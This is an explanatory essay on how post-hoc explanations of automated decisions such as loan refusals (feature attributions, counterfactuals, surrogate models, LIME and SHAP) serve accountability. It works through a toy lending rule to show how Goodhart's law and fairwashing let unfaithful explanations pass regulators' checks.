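# Explanations of automated decisions as accountability tools, and how Goodhart's law undermines them

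## Automated decisions, the explanations given for them, and Goodhart's law

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes wholly or largely by itself. Banks use such models for loan applications, employers for job applications, and universities for admissions. Some courts consult them on bail and sentencing. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and issues the explanation.

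A typical model combines dozens or hundreds of facts about each person in ways that nobody, including its developers, can follow by reading it. One remedy is to use only models simple enough to read. The other is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision that a separate procedure produces afterwards. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations appeal to providers because they don't have to simplify the model or disclose it.

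What such an account should contain depends on what people want it for. A group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists took up that question by looking at when American law makes human beings explain themselves. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, concluded that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the result. In practice it should answer at least one of three questions:

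1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

Explanations take time and money, so nobody has to explain every decision. The same group found that society tends to demand an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, someone could act on a mistake if it were found, and there is some reason to suspect one. A casino cannot ask a gambler to justify a bet at roulette. A judge must give reasons for a sentence so that the defendant can find and challenge an error, but a jury does not have to give reasons. A loan refusal easily meets the first two conditions. Suspicion can come from the inputs (the lender had access to the applicant's race), from the outcome (a near-identical applicant got the loan) or from the lender's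 incentives, if it stands to gain from a bad decision.

Decision subjects are the most obvious recipients of explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that they could use an explanation to understand a decision, to contest it and to alter future decisions. Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong and asking the provider or a court to reverse it, while recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. The two conflict, because an applicant who tries to earn more money to qualify next time has, for practical purposes, accepted the refusal.

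Regulators use explanations to check whether a provider used a factor that the law forbids or ignored one that it requires. Auditors examine many decisions and their explanations, sometimes on behalf of decision subjects who can see only their own case. Courts use explanations to settle disputes. In most American discrimination cases, the plaintiff first produces some evidence of bias, and the defendant must then offer a competing explanation. Providers give explanations partly because statutes require them to, though how much they must disclose is contested. All of these uses depend on the explanation being true. Bordt and colleagues observe that a false explanation will not help anyone do better next time and may make a bad decision impossible to challenge.

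### One refusal and three kinds of explanation

A very small model makes the differences between explanations easy to see. Suppose that a lender approves an application if

income + 4 × years + 12 × G ≥ 60

where income is in thousands, years is the time the applicant has spent in the present job, and G is 1 for members of one demographic group and 0 for members of the other. Group membership is worth 12 points, as much as 12,000 of income or three years in the job. A real lender would hardly write this down. Real models have far more inputs, and they can reconstruct a person's group from other data, such as shopping patterns, without anyone having entered it. The advantage of the toy rule is that the reader knows exactly what the decision depends on and can hold any explanation up against it.

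An applicant has an income of 40, two years in the job and G = 0. The score is 40 + 8 + 0 = 48, which is 12 points short, and the lender refuses.

The first kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the decision. These shares divide up the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score, so the method needs a baseline. Here the baseline is the average applicant, with an income of 50, four years in the job and a G of 0.5 (half of all applicants belong to each group), who scores 50 + 16 + 6 = 72.

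| Input | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 1 | −10 |
| Years in job | 2 | 4 | 4 | −8 |
| G | 0 | 0.5 | 12 | −6 |

The contributions add up to −24, the difference between 72 and 48. A letter to the applicant would probably say that low income counted most, followed by a short time in the job and then group membership. That answers the question about main factors, and every figure in it is correct. Yet group membership, which has the smallest contribution, could have reversed the decision on its own. Its contribution is −6 rather than −12 only because the average applicant is halfway between the two groups.

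A counterfactual explanation makes that visible by stating what would have had to differ in the person's data for the decision to change. Any one of three changes would have brought this applicant to exactly 60: 12,000 more income, three more years in the job, or membership of the other group. Combinations also work, such as 4,000 more income and two more years in the job. The provider usually searches for an altered version of the applicant that is as close as possible to the real one but gets the other result, then reports the difference in a sentence such as "you would have received the loan had your income been 12,000 higher".

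The first two changes offer recourse to an applicant who can earn more or wait. The third offers none, but a lawyer would want to see it. It also answers the question about similar cases, since a second applicant with the same income, the same two years and G = 1 scores 60 and gets the loan. Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that nobody has to understand the inside of a model to run this test. An examiner submits the same application with only the group changed and checks whether the result changes.

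The third kind is a surrogate model, a simple model built to imitate a complex one and presented as its explanation. For this lender, a surrogate might be the rule "approve if income + 4 × years is at least 54". Like the lender, it refuses our applicant, and it agrees with the lender about everyone whose income and job points total less than 48 or at least 60. Between those totals, it refuses members of the favoured group with fewer than 54 points, whom the lender accepts, and accepts members of the other group with 54 or more, whom the lender refuses.

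An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which it predicts the same outcome as the model. If eight applicants in a hundred fall into those two gaps, the surrogate has a fidelity of 92 per cent. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what the decision in fact depended on. The surrogate is unfaithful in an important respect, because it has no term for G. Many papers use the two words interchangeably, but fidelity is much easier to measure because it only requires comparing outputs.

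### How LIME and SHAP reach their numbers

The attribution above takes a minute of arithmetic because there are only three inputs and the weights are known. When nobody can interpret a model's internal workings, the explainer can only submit cases and record the outputs. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known feature attribution methods, use these outputs in different ways to calculate a number for each input.

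LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and is in effect a surrogate for the neighbourhood of a single case. The procedure begins by making many altered copies of the case. For a text this means deleting words at random, for an image greying out patches, and for a loan application one can vary the entries. The model then scores every copy. Copies that resemble the original closely get a large weight and distant ones a small weight, and LIME fits a simple weighted sum, limited to a handful of inputs, that reproduces the model's answers on those copies as well as it can. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

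L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the model under explanation, π measures closeness to the case, L is the error that *g* makes in imitating *f* nearby, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Applied to the toy lender's score, which is a weighted sum already, a fit without that limit would simply recover the weights 1, 4 and 12.

The method is workable because it is restricted to a neighbourhood, where a curved boundary between approval and refusal looks nearly straight. This restriction also limits what the result means, since an input that matters a great deal across all applicants may not matter near this one, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the boundary curves sharply even within the neighbourhood, there may be no simple weighted sum that describes it.

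"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, shows why people wanted a tool for explaining a classifier's predictions. In one example, a classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. LIME exposed a problem that the accuracy figure had not revealed. The classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

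*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains a score by revealing the facts about a person one at a time. Before anything is known about our applicant, the best guess at the score is the average, 72. Revealing the income lowers it to 62, adding the years in the job lowers it to 54, and adding the group lowers it to 48. SHAP attributes to each fact the change it caused, which again gives −10, −8 and −6.

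The order in which facts are revealed makes no difference for a plain weighted sum, but it does for most models, and the lender's final yes or no is an example. Facts not yet revealed are set to their averages. In the order just given, the answer changes from yes to no when the years are revealed (the score drops from 62 to 54), so the refusal is attributed entirely to the years. If the years are revealed first and the income second, the answer changes at the income (64 to 54). Each of the three facts changes the answer to no in exactly two of the six possible orders. SHAP averages over all the orders, so it attributes a third of the refusal to each fact.

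This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only method of explaining an output as a sum of contributions that has all three of these properties. First, the contributions add up to the model's output. Second, an absent input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, its share does not fall.

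The theorem depends on a rule for what the model would have answered with some inputs missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the choice of this rule remains open and affects the numbers. Filling in the averages, as above, is one option. The number of combinations also doubles with every input, from eight for the toy lender to over a billion for a model with thirty inputs, so in practice programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations. One popular version, Kernel SHAP, does this with a weighted fit much like LIME's.

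### Goodhart's law

There are several workable ways to explain a decision, and at least one of them has caught a real fault that an accuracy test missed. Regulators and auditors worry that explanations may stop being informative once consequences depend on them. This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being informative once someone rewards people for meeting it.

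Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began to set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property crash could explain some of this, but the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a recollection that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation and says that its later fame was a surprise.

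The social scientist Donald Campbell had similarly argued that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell and Goodhart differ slightly in emphasis. *Building less-flawed metrics* describes Campbell as concerned with participants who exploit a metric, and Goodhart with a statistical relationship that breaks down when the rules change.

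The slogan covers several different failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them. Each involves a goal that somebody cares about and a proxy, the measurable thing that stands in for it.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, and it is unavoidable. An imperfect proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest scores selects partly for luck. If real reliability and chance each account for half the variation in a credit score, applicants who score 20 points above the mean will, on average, be only 10 points above it in reliability.

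In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, selecting on a proxy leads to a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low at speeds above those they were designed for, and the link between the reading and the damage changes.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the person in charge acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, but the students learn nothing as a result.

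The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call only supposed history, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras for the money.

Goodhart's law can affect both the score and the explanation in automated lending. The score is a proxy for the likelihood of repayment, and applicants have good reason to raise it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, list consumer credit among the uses of machine learning directly exposed to the law. In their mathematical model, applicants put more effort into manipulating inputs that carry more weight. For the explanation, the goal is a proper decision with a true account of it, and the proxy is whatever the recipient can check. This may be a fidelity figure, a list of respectable reasons, or plausibility,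 meaning how reasonable the explanation seems to its reader. Here the provider, rather than the applicant, has a reason to raise the proxy.

The strength of that reason depends on the setting. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the parties' interests conflict. The researchers who examined the classifier of religious posts were looking for faults and were glad to find one. A bank that explains a refusal to a customer who may sue does not want faults found, and on their argument it has an incentive to make its decision incontestable. Their argument does not establish how often banks act on that incentive. A provider that expects to deal with the same people for years also has some incentive to be truthful, because it loses their trust if a false explanation comes to light. It risks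 much less in a single exchange. A refused applicant usually deals with the bank only once, and so is in a weaker position than a supervisor that sees the same bank every year.

Supervisors have interests of their own, however. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may hold back from acting on manipulation they notice so that they can claim success. A regulator that centres its policy on explanations could have the same incentive.

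The proxy can already be measured. Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed treating the explanation system as separate from the model and counting how often the two give the same answer, both for the original case and after small changes to it. They suggested that regulation could then require a system to be explainable in a set proportion of cases. The measure is sensible and would quickly expose a careless surrogate, but a legal threshold would make it a target in Strathern's sense, and even an honest provider will run into the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If the provider builds twenty surrogates, tests them all on the same few hundred applicants and files the one with the highest fidelity, part of that surrogate's lead is due to chance in the sample.

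## How an explanation can pass its checks and still mislead

A fidelity threshold is only one of the checks that an explanation may have to pass. A regulator may also look through the stated reasons for anything the law forbids, and the decision subject will consider whether they sound sensible. The argument that such checks provide little accountability has five steps:

1. Regulators, auditors and courts treat explanations as evidence that decisions are proper.
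2. The provider produces the explanations.
3. The provider's interests differ from the recipient's.
4. An explanation can pass the available checks without being faithful.
5. Passing the checks therefore stops being good evidence of a proper decision.

Bordt and colleagues defend a version of this argument about post-hoc explanations. Every step can be challenged, and the list doesn't give enough support for the conclusion, which depends on how often explanations of improper decisions pass their checks.

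### Evidence that the provider writes

Financial supervisors openly use explanations as evidence. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities, so that supervisors can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firm accountable for them. Guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that an insurer could deploy a complex model on condition that it also deploys an explanation tool such as LIME or Shapley values. The guidance acknowledges that these tools have limits and recommends considering simpler models where the risks are high. Even so, an insurer under this condition would have to produce explanations in order to use the model.

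The provider that issues the explanations also chooses the explanation method, its settings and often the data the method compares the applicant with. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) mentions calls for standards that would stop providers from tailoring explanations entirely at their own discretion.

A company can control an explanation without understanding the model behind it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents only partially understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examined car lenders and reported in *Supervisory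 Highlights* (2025) that some of their models had more than a thousand inputs, and that the lenders had not validated that their procedure for selecting reasons produced accurate results. The CFPB did not allege that the lenders meant to mislead anyone, and the reasons they gave may have been accurate.

### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts by people's goals, not their honesty. A company that builds a program for diagnosing skin cancer works closely with the doctors who will use it, and both want the program to find cancers, so an explanation that exposes a fault helps them both. In lending, hiring, university admissions and bail, by contrast, Bordt and colleagues expect the provider's incentives and greater power to shape the explanation it gives.

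The conflict between a bank and an applicant is narrower than the word "adversarial" suggests, since neither gains from a loan that the applicant can't repay. Their interests diverge after a refusal, when the bank wants to close the file and the applicant wants grounds to reopen it. An explanation can then mislead without anyone lying, because a compliance officer who has two defensible accounts of the same refusal can send the one less likely to draw a complaint.

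A cooperative context can also become adversarial. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree". A heat map that helped a radiologist read a scan may become evidence if the patient sues, and the hospital and the patient would then want different things from it.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Whether a provider can act on its interests depends on what the checks measure. Anyone who can run the model can calculate fidelity, because it concerns outputs, and readers can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation. An explanation is evidence about a decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the decision in fact depended on, but there is no settled test for faithfulness. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of a universally accepted measure of correctness or completeness among the limitations of current explanation techniques.

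The toy lender shows how widely an explanation's plausibility, fidelity and faithfulness can differ. The lender approves an application when income + 4 × years + 12 × G reaches 60, and the surrogate "approve if income + 4 × years is at least 54" agreed with it in 92 per cent of cases. The surrogate is plausible because most people expect a lender to look at income and job stability. The true rule has perfect fidelity and faithfulness, but an applicant would find it outrageous.

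Where the surrogate makes errors matters as much as how often. All its errors concern people with at least 48 but fewer than 60 points for income and job, the only people whose group can affect the result. The 92 per cent figure is an average that also includes everyone whose finances alone decide the result. A fidelity test can also miss the problem when the surrogate predicts correctly. Our applicant, with 48 points, is refused under both rules, so the test counts the case as a success, even though the applicant would have been accepted as a member of the other group.

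Plausibility is no better a guide. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on real breast cancer data, where it reached 96 per cent accuracy, and again on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so someone judging the explanations by how sensible they looked could easily have approved the useless model.

Researchers have tried to measure faithfulness more directly. One score for text, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when the words highlighted by the explanation are deleted. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a two-sentence film review. If the model is 70 per cent confident that the review is positive, and 40 per cent confident after the deletion, the score is 0.3. A companion score, sufficiency, comes from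 keeping only the highlighted words. But a review with words missing is not a normal review, and the model's confidence may fall merely because the text is strange. Hsia and colleagues pushed scores of this kind close to their maximum without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews.

Better scores would not solve every problem, because some lie in the explanations themselves. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common explanations of single decisions are uninformative if one assumes little or nothing about the model. For example, a letter might state that an applicant would have been approved with 12,000 more income. The applicant learns what the model does at one other point, but a sufficiently irregular model could still refuse somebody with 13,000 more. Counterfactual explanations like this one do become informative if there is a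 limit to how fast the model's score can change as the inputs change. The paper conjectures that, in general, a model can have useful explanations of this type for every case only if it is already simple. If so, these explanations are least dependable for complex models, which are the ones people most need help understanding.

An honest provider's explanations can also be unstable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that tiny differences between two cases can produce very different explanations even when the model's prediction is the same. Two nearly identical applicants may then receive different reasons for the same refusal, and each may find the reasons sensible because they see only their own.

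### Two theorems about misleading explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, worked out conditions under which a misleading explanation will pass. They consider a model B, a surrogate E that serves as its explanation, and a reader who sees only E. The reader expects to find some inputs in the explanation (the desired ones), expects not to find others (the prohibited ones), and has no view about the rest. The error L(E, B) is the share of cases in which E and B give different answers, so fidelity is 1 − L(E, B).

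The reader in this theory checks that the explanation is acceptable, meaning that it contains the desired inputs and none of the prohibited ones, and that its error does not exceed a tolerated amount. In effect, the first check is for plausibility and the second is for fidelity. An explanation misleads if it persuades the reader to trust a model that they would reject if they saw how it works.

Their first theorem is that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading in this sense. The proof is an example with two inputs, one desired and one prohibited, that always have the same value. The model approves a case when the prohibited input is zero or more. According to the explanation, it approves when the desired input is zero or more. Since the two inputs are always equal, the explanation always gives the same answer as the model, and L(E, B) = 0.

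The same thing can happen with the toy lender. Suppose that everyone in the favoured group lives north of the river and nobody else does. A surrogate that awards 12 points for a northern address instead of for group membership then matches the lender in every case without mentioning the group. Raising the fidelity threshold won't help, because there is no error to find. The two rules could disagree only over a northerner with G = 0 or a southerner with G = 1, and no such people exist. An examiner could submit an application for an invented one, but that would test the model rather than the explanation.

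Perfect overlap between inputs is unusual, so the second theorem covers cases in which the permitted inputs reveal a prohibited one only approximately. It needs a few more symbols:

- E is the best explanation of the model B when the explanation may use any input.
- B₊ is the acceptable model that imitates B most closely. It uses the desired inputs and none of the prohibited ones.
- e_R is L(B₊, B), the share of cases in which this substitute and the real model disagree. It is small when the permitted inputs give away the prohibited one.
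- E₊ is the best acceptable explanation of B₊.
- e_A is the fidelity lost by insisting on an acceptable explanation of B₊. It equals the error of E₊ minus the error of the best unrestricted explanation, with both errors measured against B₊.
- t is the tolerated error.

If the reader would reject B itself, and

L(E, B) + 2e_R + e_A ≤ t

then E₊ passes both checks as an explanation of B, and misleads.

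If L(E, B) = 0.02, e_R = 0.04, e_A = 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.15, the misleading explanation passes, because 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.11. Counting disagreements among 100 applicants shows why. E disagrees with the model on 2 of them and the substitute disagrees with the model on 4, so E and the substitute disagree on at most 6. The best explanation of the substitute does at least as well as E, so it also disagrees with the substitute on at most 6. Making that explanation acceptable adds 1 more, so the result, E₊, disagrees with the substitute on at most 7. The substitute differs from the model on 4, so E₊ differs from the model on at most 11. Its fidelity is therefore at least 89 per cent, above the required 85. The 4 is counted twice, once when comparing E with the substitute and once when comparing E₊ with the model.

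A regulator could lower the tolerance to 0.10, which would remove the guarantee in this example and still admit the honest explanation, whose error is only 0.02. But 11 disagreements is the worst case, and a misleading explanation may have far fewer. In the bail model that Lakkaraju and Bastani later used to study law students' trust, an explanation without race or gender matched the model in 98.2 per cent of cases, against 98.9 per cent for one that included both. A threshold would have to fall within that gap of 0.7 percentage points to reject the first explanation and accept the second.

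The guarantee depends largely on e_R, which counts double in the sum. If e_R were 0.07 in the example, the sum would be 0.17 and the theorem would no longer guarantee that a misleading explanation passes. In practice, then, much depends on how much the permitted inputs reveal about the prohibited one. A model with very many inputs offers more ways to infer it. The CFPB's examiners noted that, with so many variables, it was difficult to monitor whether any of them, alone or in combination, acted as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race.

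Readers can respond by prohibiting more inputs. A reader who knows that the favoured group lives in the north will also object to the northern address, and an acceptable explanation must then leave it out. The theorems assume a reader with a fixed list of good and bad inputs, which describes a compliance checklist better than a suspicious lawyer. But even the lawyer would struggle to recognise a proxy made up of forty inputs that each look harmless.

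Fairwashing is the practice of making an unfair model look fair through its explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews work in which researchers built discriminatory models whose standard explanations looked innocent. This work shows that fairwashing is possible, but not how often banks or employers do it.

### How much a pass is worth

A pass can still be evidence that a model is proper, even if some improper models also pass. How strong that evidence is depends on how much more often proper models pass than improper ones.

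Suppose that 80 of every 100 lenders use a proper model and 20 use an improper one. Before anything depends on the check, 90 per cent of the proper models and 30 per cent of the improper ones pass it. Of the 78 models that pass, 72 are proper, so a regulator who sees a pass can be 92 per cent confident that the model is proper. The check then becomes a legal requirement, and lenders work on their explanations until 95 per cent of the proper models and 90 per cent of the improper ones pass. Now 76 of the 94 models that pass are proper, so a pass justifies only 81 per cent confidence, barely more than the 80 per cent the regulator would have had without the check.

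These numbers are invented, and the strength of the argument depends on the real ones. If very few improper models pass, explanations remain useful evidence despite the theorems. The theorems and the demonstrations of fairwashing show that the pass rate for improper models can rise. To find out whether it has, a regulator would need a sample of deployed models and an independent way to classify them as proper or improper.

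The pass rate can rise without anyone intending to deceive. Three of the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish need no opponent, and each has a counterpart here:

| Variant | How an unfaithful explanation comes to pass | Need anyone intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The provider tests many surrogates and files the top scorer, which was partly lucky | No |
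| Extremal | Developers push a score into a range where it no longer tracks faithfulness | No |
| Causal | The provider changes the explanation directly and leaves the model as it was | No |
| Adversarial | The provider, with aims of its own, looks for an explanation that passes and suits it | Often, though self-interest is enough |

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes what amounts to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. A score may start out as a decent measure because researchers compared it with actual explanation quality on the systems of the day. Developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score. These systems no longer resemble the ones researchers tested it on, so its validity can "wear off" even though every developer acted in good faith. Fidelity could become less valid in the same way. A surrogate that matches a model only 60 per cent of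 the time has probably missed something important, but a rise from 97 to 98 per cent may have nothing to do with whether the surrogate includes the right inputs.

The causal variant can arise from ordinary office software. If a system writes refusal letters by choosing from a fixed list of reasons that the legal department has approved, every letter will look respectable, whatever the model did. In 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over allegations that included inaccurate refusal notices. According to the National Law Review, the notices allegedly failed to give the real basis for refusals because of limitations in the system's design. Earnest denied the allegations and settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student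 loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). If the allegation was right, a design limitation was enough to produce false reasons without anyone planning them.

A provider that wants to mislead rarely needs a new mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant note that agents with their own goals work through the other kinds of failure. A lender can test two hundred surrogates instead of twenty, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance, or it can deliberately restrict the list of printable reasons. The regulator unintentionally supplies the motive by rewarding the measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story of the bounty on cobras. An outsider who sees only the letter may be unable to tell a deliberate omission from a careless one.

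El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed. Harm becomes more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps occur more often than under a bell curve. Either form seems possible for explanations. If high-scoring surrogates are all slightly wrong in different ways, a stricter threshold wastes effort. But if a few score well while concealing something serious, choosing the highest scorer may favor these, and recipients could end up worse informed than with no explanation.

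### Shared interests, reputation and penalties

The best-developed defence of post-hoc explanations comes from medicine, where the parties' interests are most closely aligned. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to critics who regard such explanations as "fool's gold". One critic, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, had argued that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. Others pointed out that researchers had obtained reassuring explanations from untrained models. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. They argue that human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and that people rely on those explanations anyway.

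They also have experimental evidence. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists using a model to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the model. With the heat map, they were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But the record is mixed, and Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge work in which teams of people and models did worse with explanations than without.

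The X-ray result is a good reason to think that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful, but it gives less support to using explanations as evidence that a decision was made properly. A radiologist has the X-ray and the training to check whether the highlighted patch contains anything suspicious, while a refused applicant has only the letter. The radiologist is also trying to get a diagnosis right, whereas the bank is accounting for a decision it has already made.

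A footnote in the same article describes a manager who rejects a technical improvement for lack of money, but is really worried about what the change would do to the manager's own role. Lack of money may still be a good justification. Hatherley and colleagues concede, however, that an insincere justification is not a reliable guide to action, because finding the money would not change the decision. The toy lender's surrogate is also an unreliable guide, even if the provider is sincere. An applicant with 48 points who relies on it will aim for 54, and may earn 6,000 more to reach it. The lender will refuse again, because the bar for this applicant's group is 60.

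The applicant has still learned that income and time in the job count, and that more of either helps. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend adding what others have called institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, what the designers did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Together with data on the system's reliability, these would give recipients more useful information than a list of factors. In a dispute, though, most of that information would also come from the provider.

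Repeated dealings give a provider a reason to be truthful, but Bordt and colleagues add that this holds only if the recipient can sensibly test the explanations. Even a supervisor that visits the same bank every year may not have such a test. A bank will suffer if its explanations fail a fidelity check, but it will lose nothing from misleading explanations that pass until somebody exposes them in another way. A bank that cares about its reputation is therefore safest giving explanations that pass the tests people actually run, so its concern for reputation offers little protection if those tests are flawed.

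Penalties for false statements also depend on discovery. An unscrupulous provider would compare its gain from a misleading explanation with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With a gain of 100,000 and a fine of 2 million, deception is profitable if that chance is below 5 per cent. Checks that the explanation passes do not raise the chance. Whistleblowers, court orders for internal documents and direct tests of the model can raise it considerably, and a large enough fine can deter deception even when the chance is small.

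An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement. Every figure in the feature attribution for the toy lender was correct, but it ranked group membership last. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that rights to explanation in data protection law typically offer weak guarantees because they do not require an explanation to be faithful to the model. The American rule on credit refusals is more demanding because the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. In May 2025, however, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on applying this rule to refusals based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*).

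Penalties that don't require proof of intent look more promising, because they also reach providers who never checked their explanations. The CFPB did not have to prove that the car lenders meant to mislead anyone before it directed them to test and validate their methods for identifying the main reasons for a refusal. The lenders changed their policies and reported on their validation work, and examiners were still reviewing those reports when the CFPB published its findings. This is an improvement on letters that nobody had tested, but it also gives lenders a new measure to meet. Without an agreed test of faithfulness, a lender has to validate its explanations against something it can calculate, such as a fidelity score, and the lender writes the report that the examiner receives.

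## Choosing among several valid explanations

A refusal usually has several true explanations, and the provider chooses which one to send. Checking that explanation for accuracy does not settle whether it was the right one to choose. Of the toy lender's three counterfactuals (more income, more years in the job, or membership of the other group), only the last reveals that the lender favours a group. A letter that mentioned only income would pass any accuracy test, and an applicant who raised their income as it suggested would get the loan.

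### Why a decision rarely has one correct explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that there is generally no "true internal reason" for a complicated model's decision, so even an expert could not find one by examining the model. The score depends on all the inputs together, and dividing it among them requires choosing a definition of "contribution". LIME measures how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's inputs, SHAP compares the applicant with other people, and some methods measure how much each input must change to alter the decision. Because these methods measure different things, they can rank the same inputs differently even when all the calculations are correct.

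The problem arises even with a simple model. Someone who knows the toy lender's entire rule must still choose a definition of "main reason" before naming the main reason for the refusal. Income contributes most when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but group membership has by far the largest weight in the formula.

Some explanations are still worse than others. "You would have been accepted with 2,000 more income" is false for this applicant, and Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out methods whose results don't depend on the model. But several true explanations usually pass such tests, and nothing in the model makes any one of them the correct choice.

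Explanations are also limited to what is in the data. If a medical model uses age and blood pressure but has no information about smoking, its explanation may point to age when smoking caused the disease. A model can predict well from inputs that merely accompany the real causes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about lending and distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Explanation methods address only the first question, though a refused applicant may well want an answer to both.

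### Four choices that change the explanation

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data. The provider normally makes all four.

To show how the choice of explanation method affects the result, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on American census data to predict from 12 inputs whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right in 87 per cent of test cases. They then explained one person's prediction in four ways, using LIME, two versions of SHAP, and an attribution derived from DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first. The methods measure different things, and Bordt and colleagues argue that this matters because the provider can pick what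 to measure.

The same method can give different explanations under different settings. LIME's results depend on the size of the neighbourhood and the number of altered copies, and a counterfactual program needs a way to compare changes in different units. Suppose a program looks for the smallest total change in income and years in the job that would get our applicant the loan. If it counts a year in the job as equal to 5,000 of income, it will recommend earning 12,000 more, because the alternative, waiting three years, counts as 15,000. If it counts a year as equal to 3,000, it will recommend waiting three years instead, and neither value is obviously wrong.

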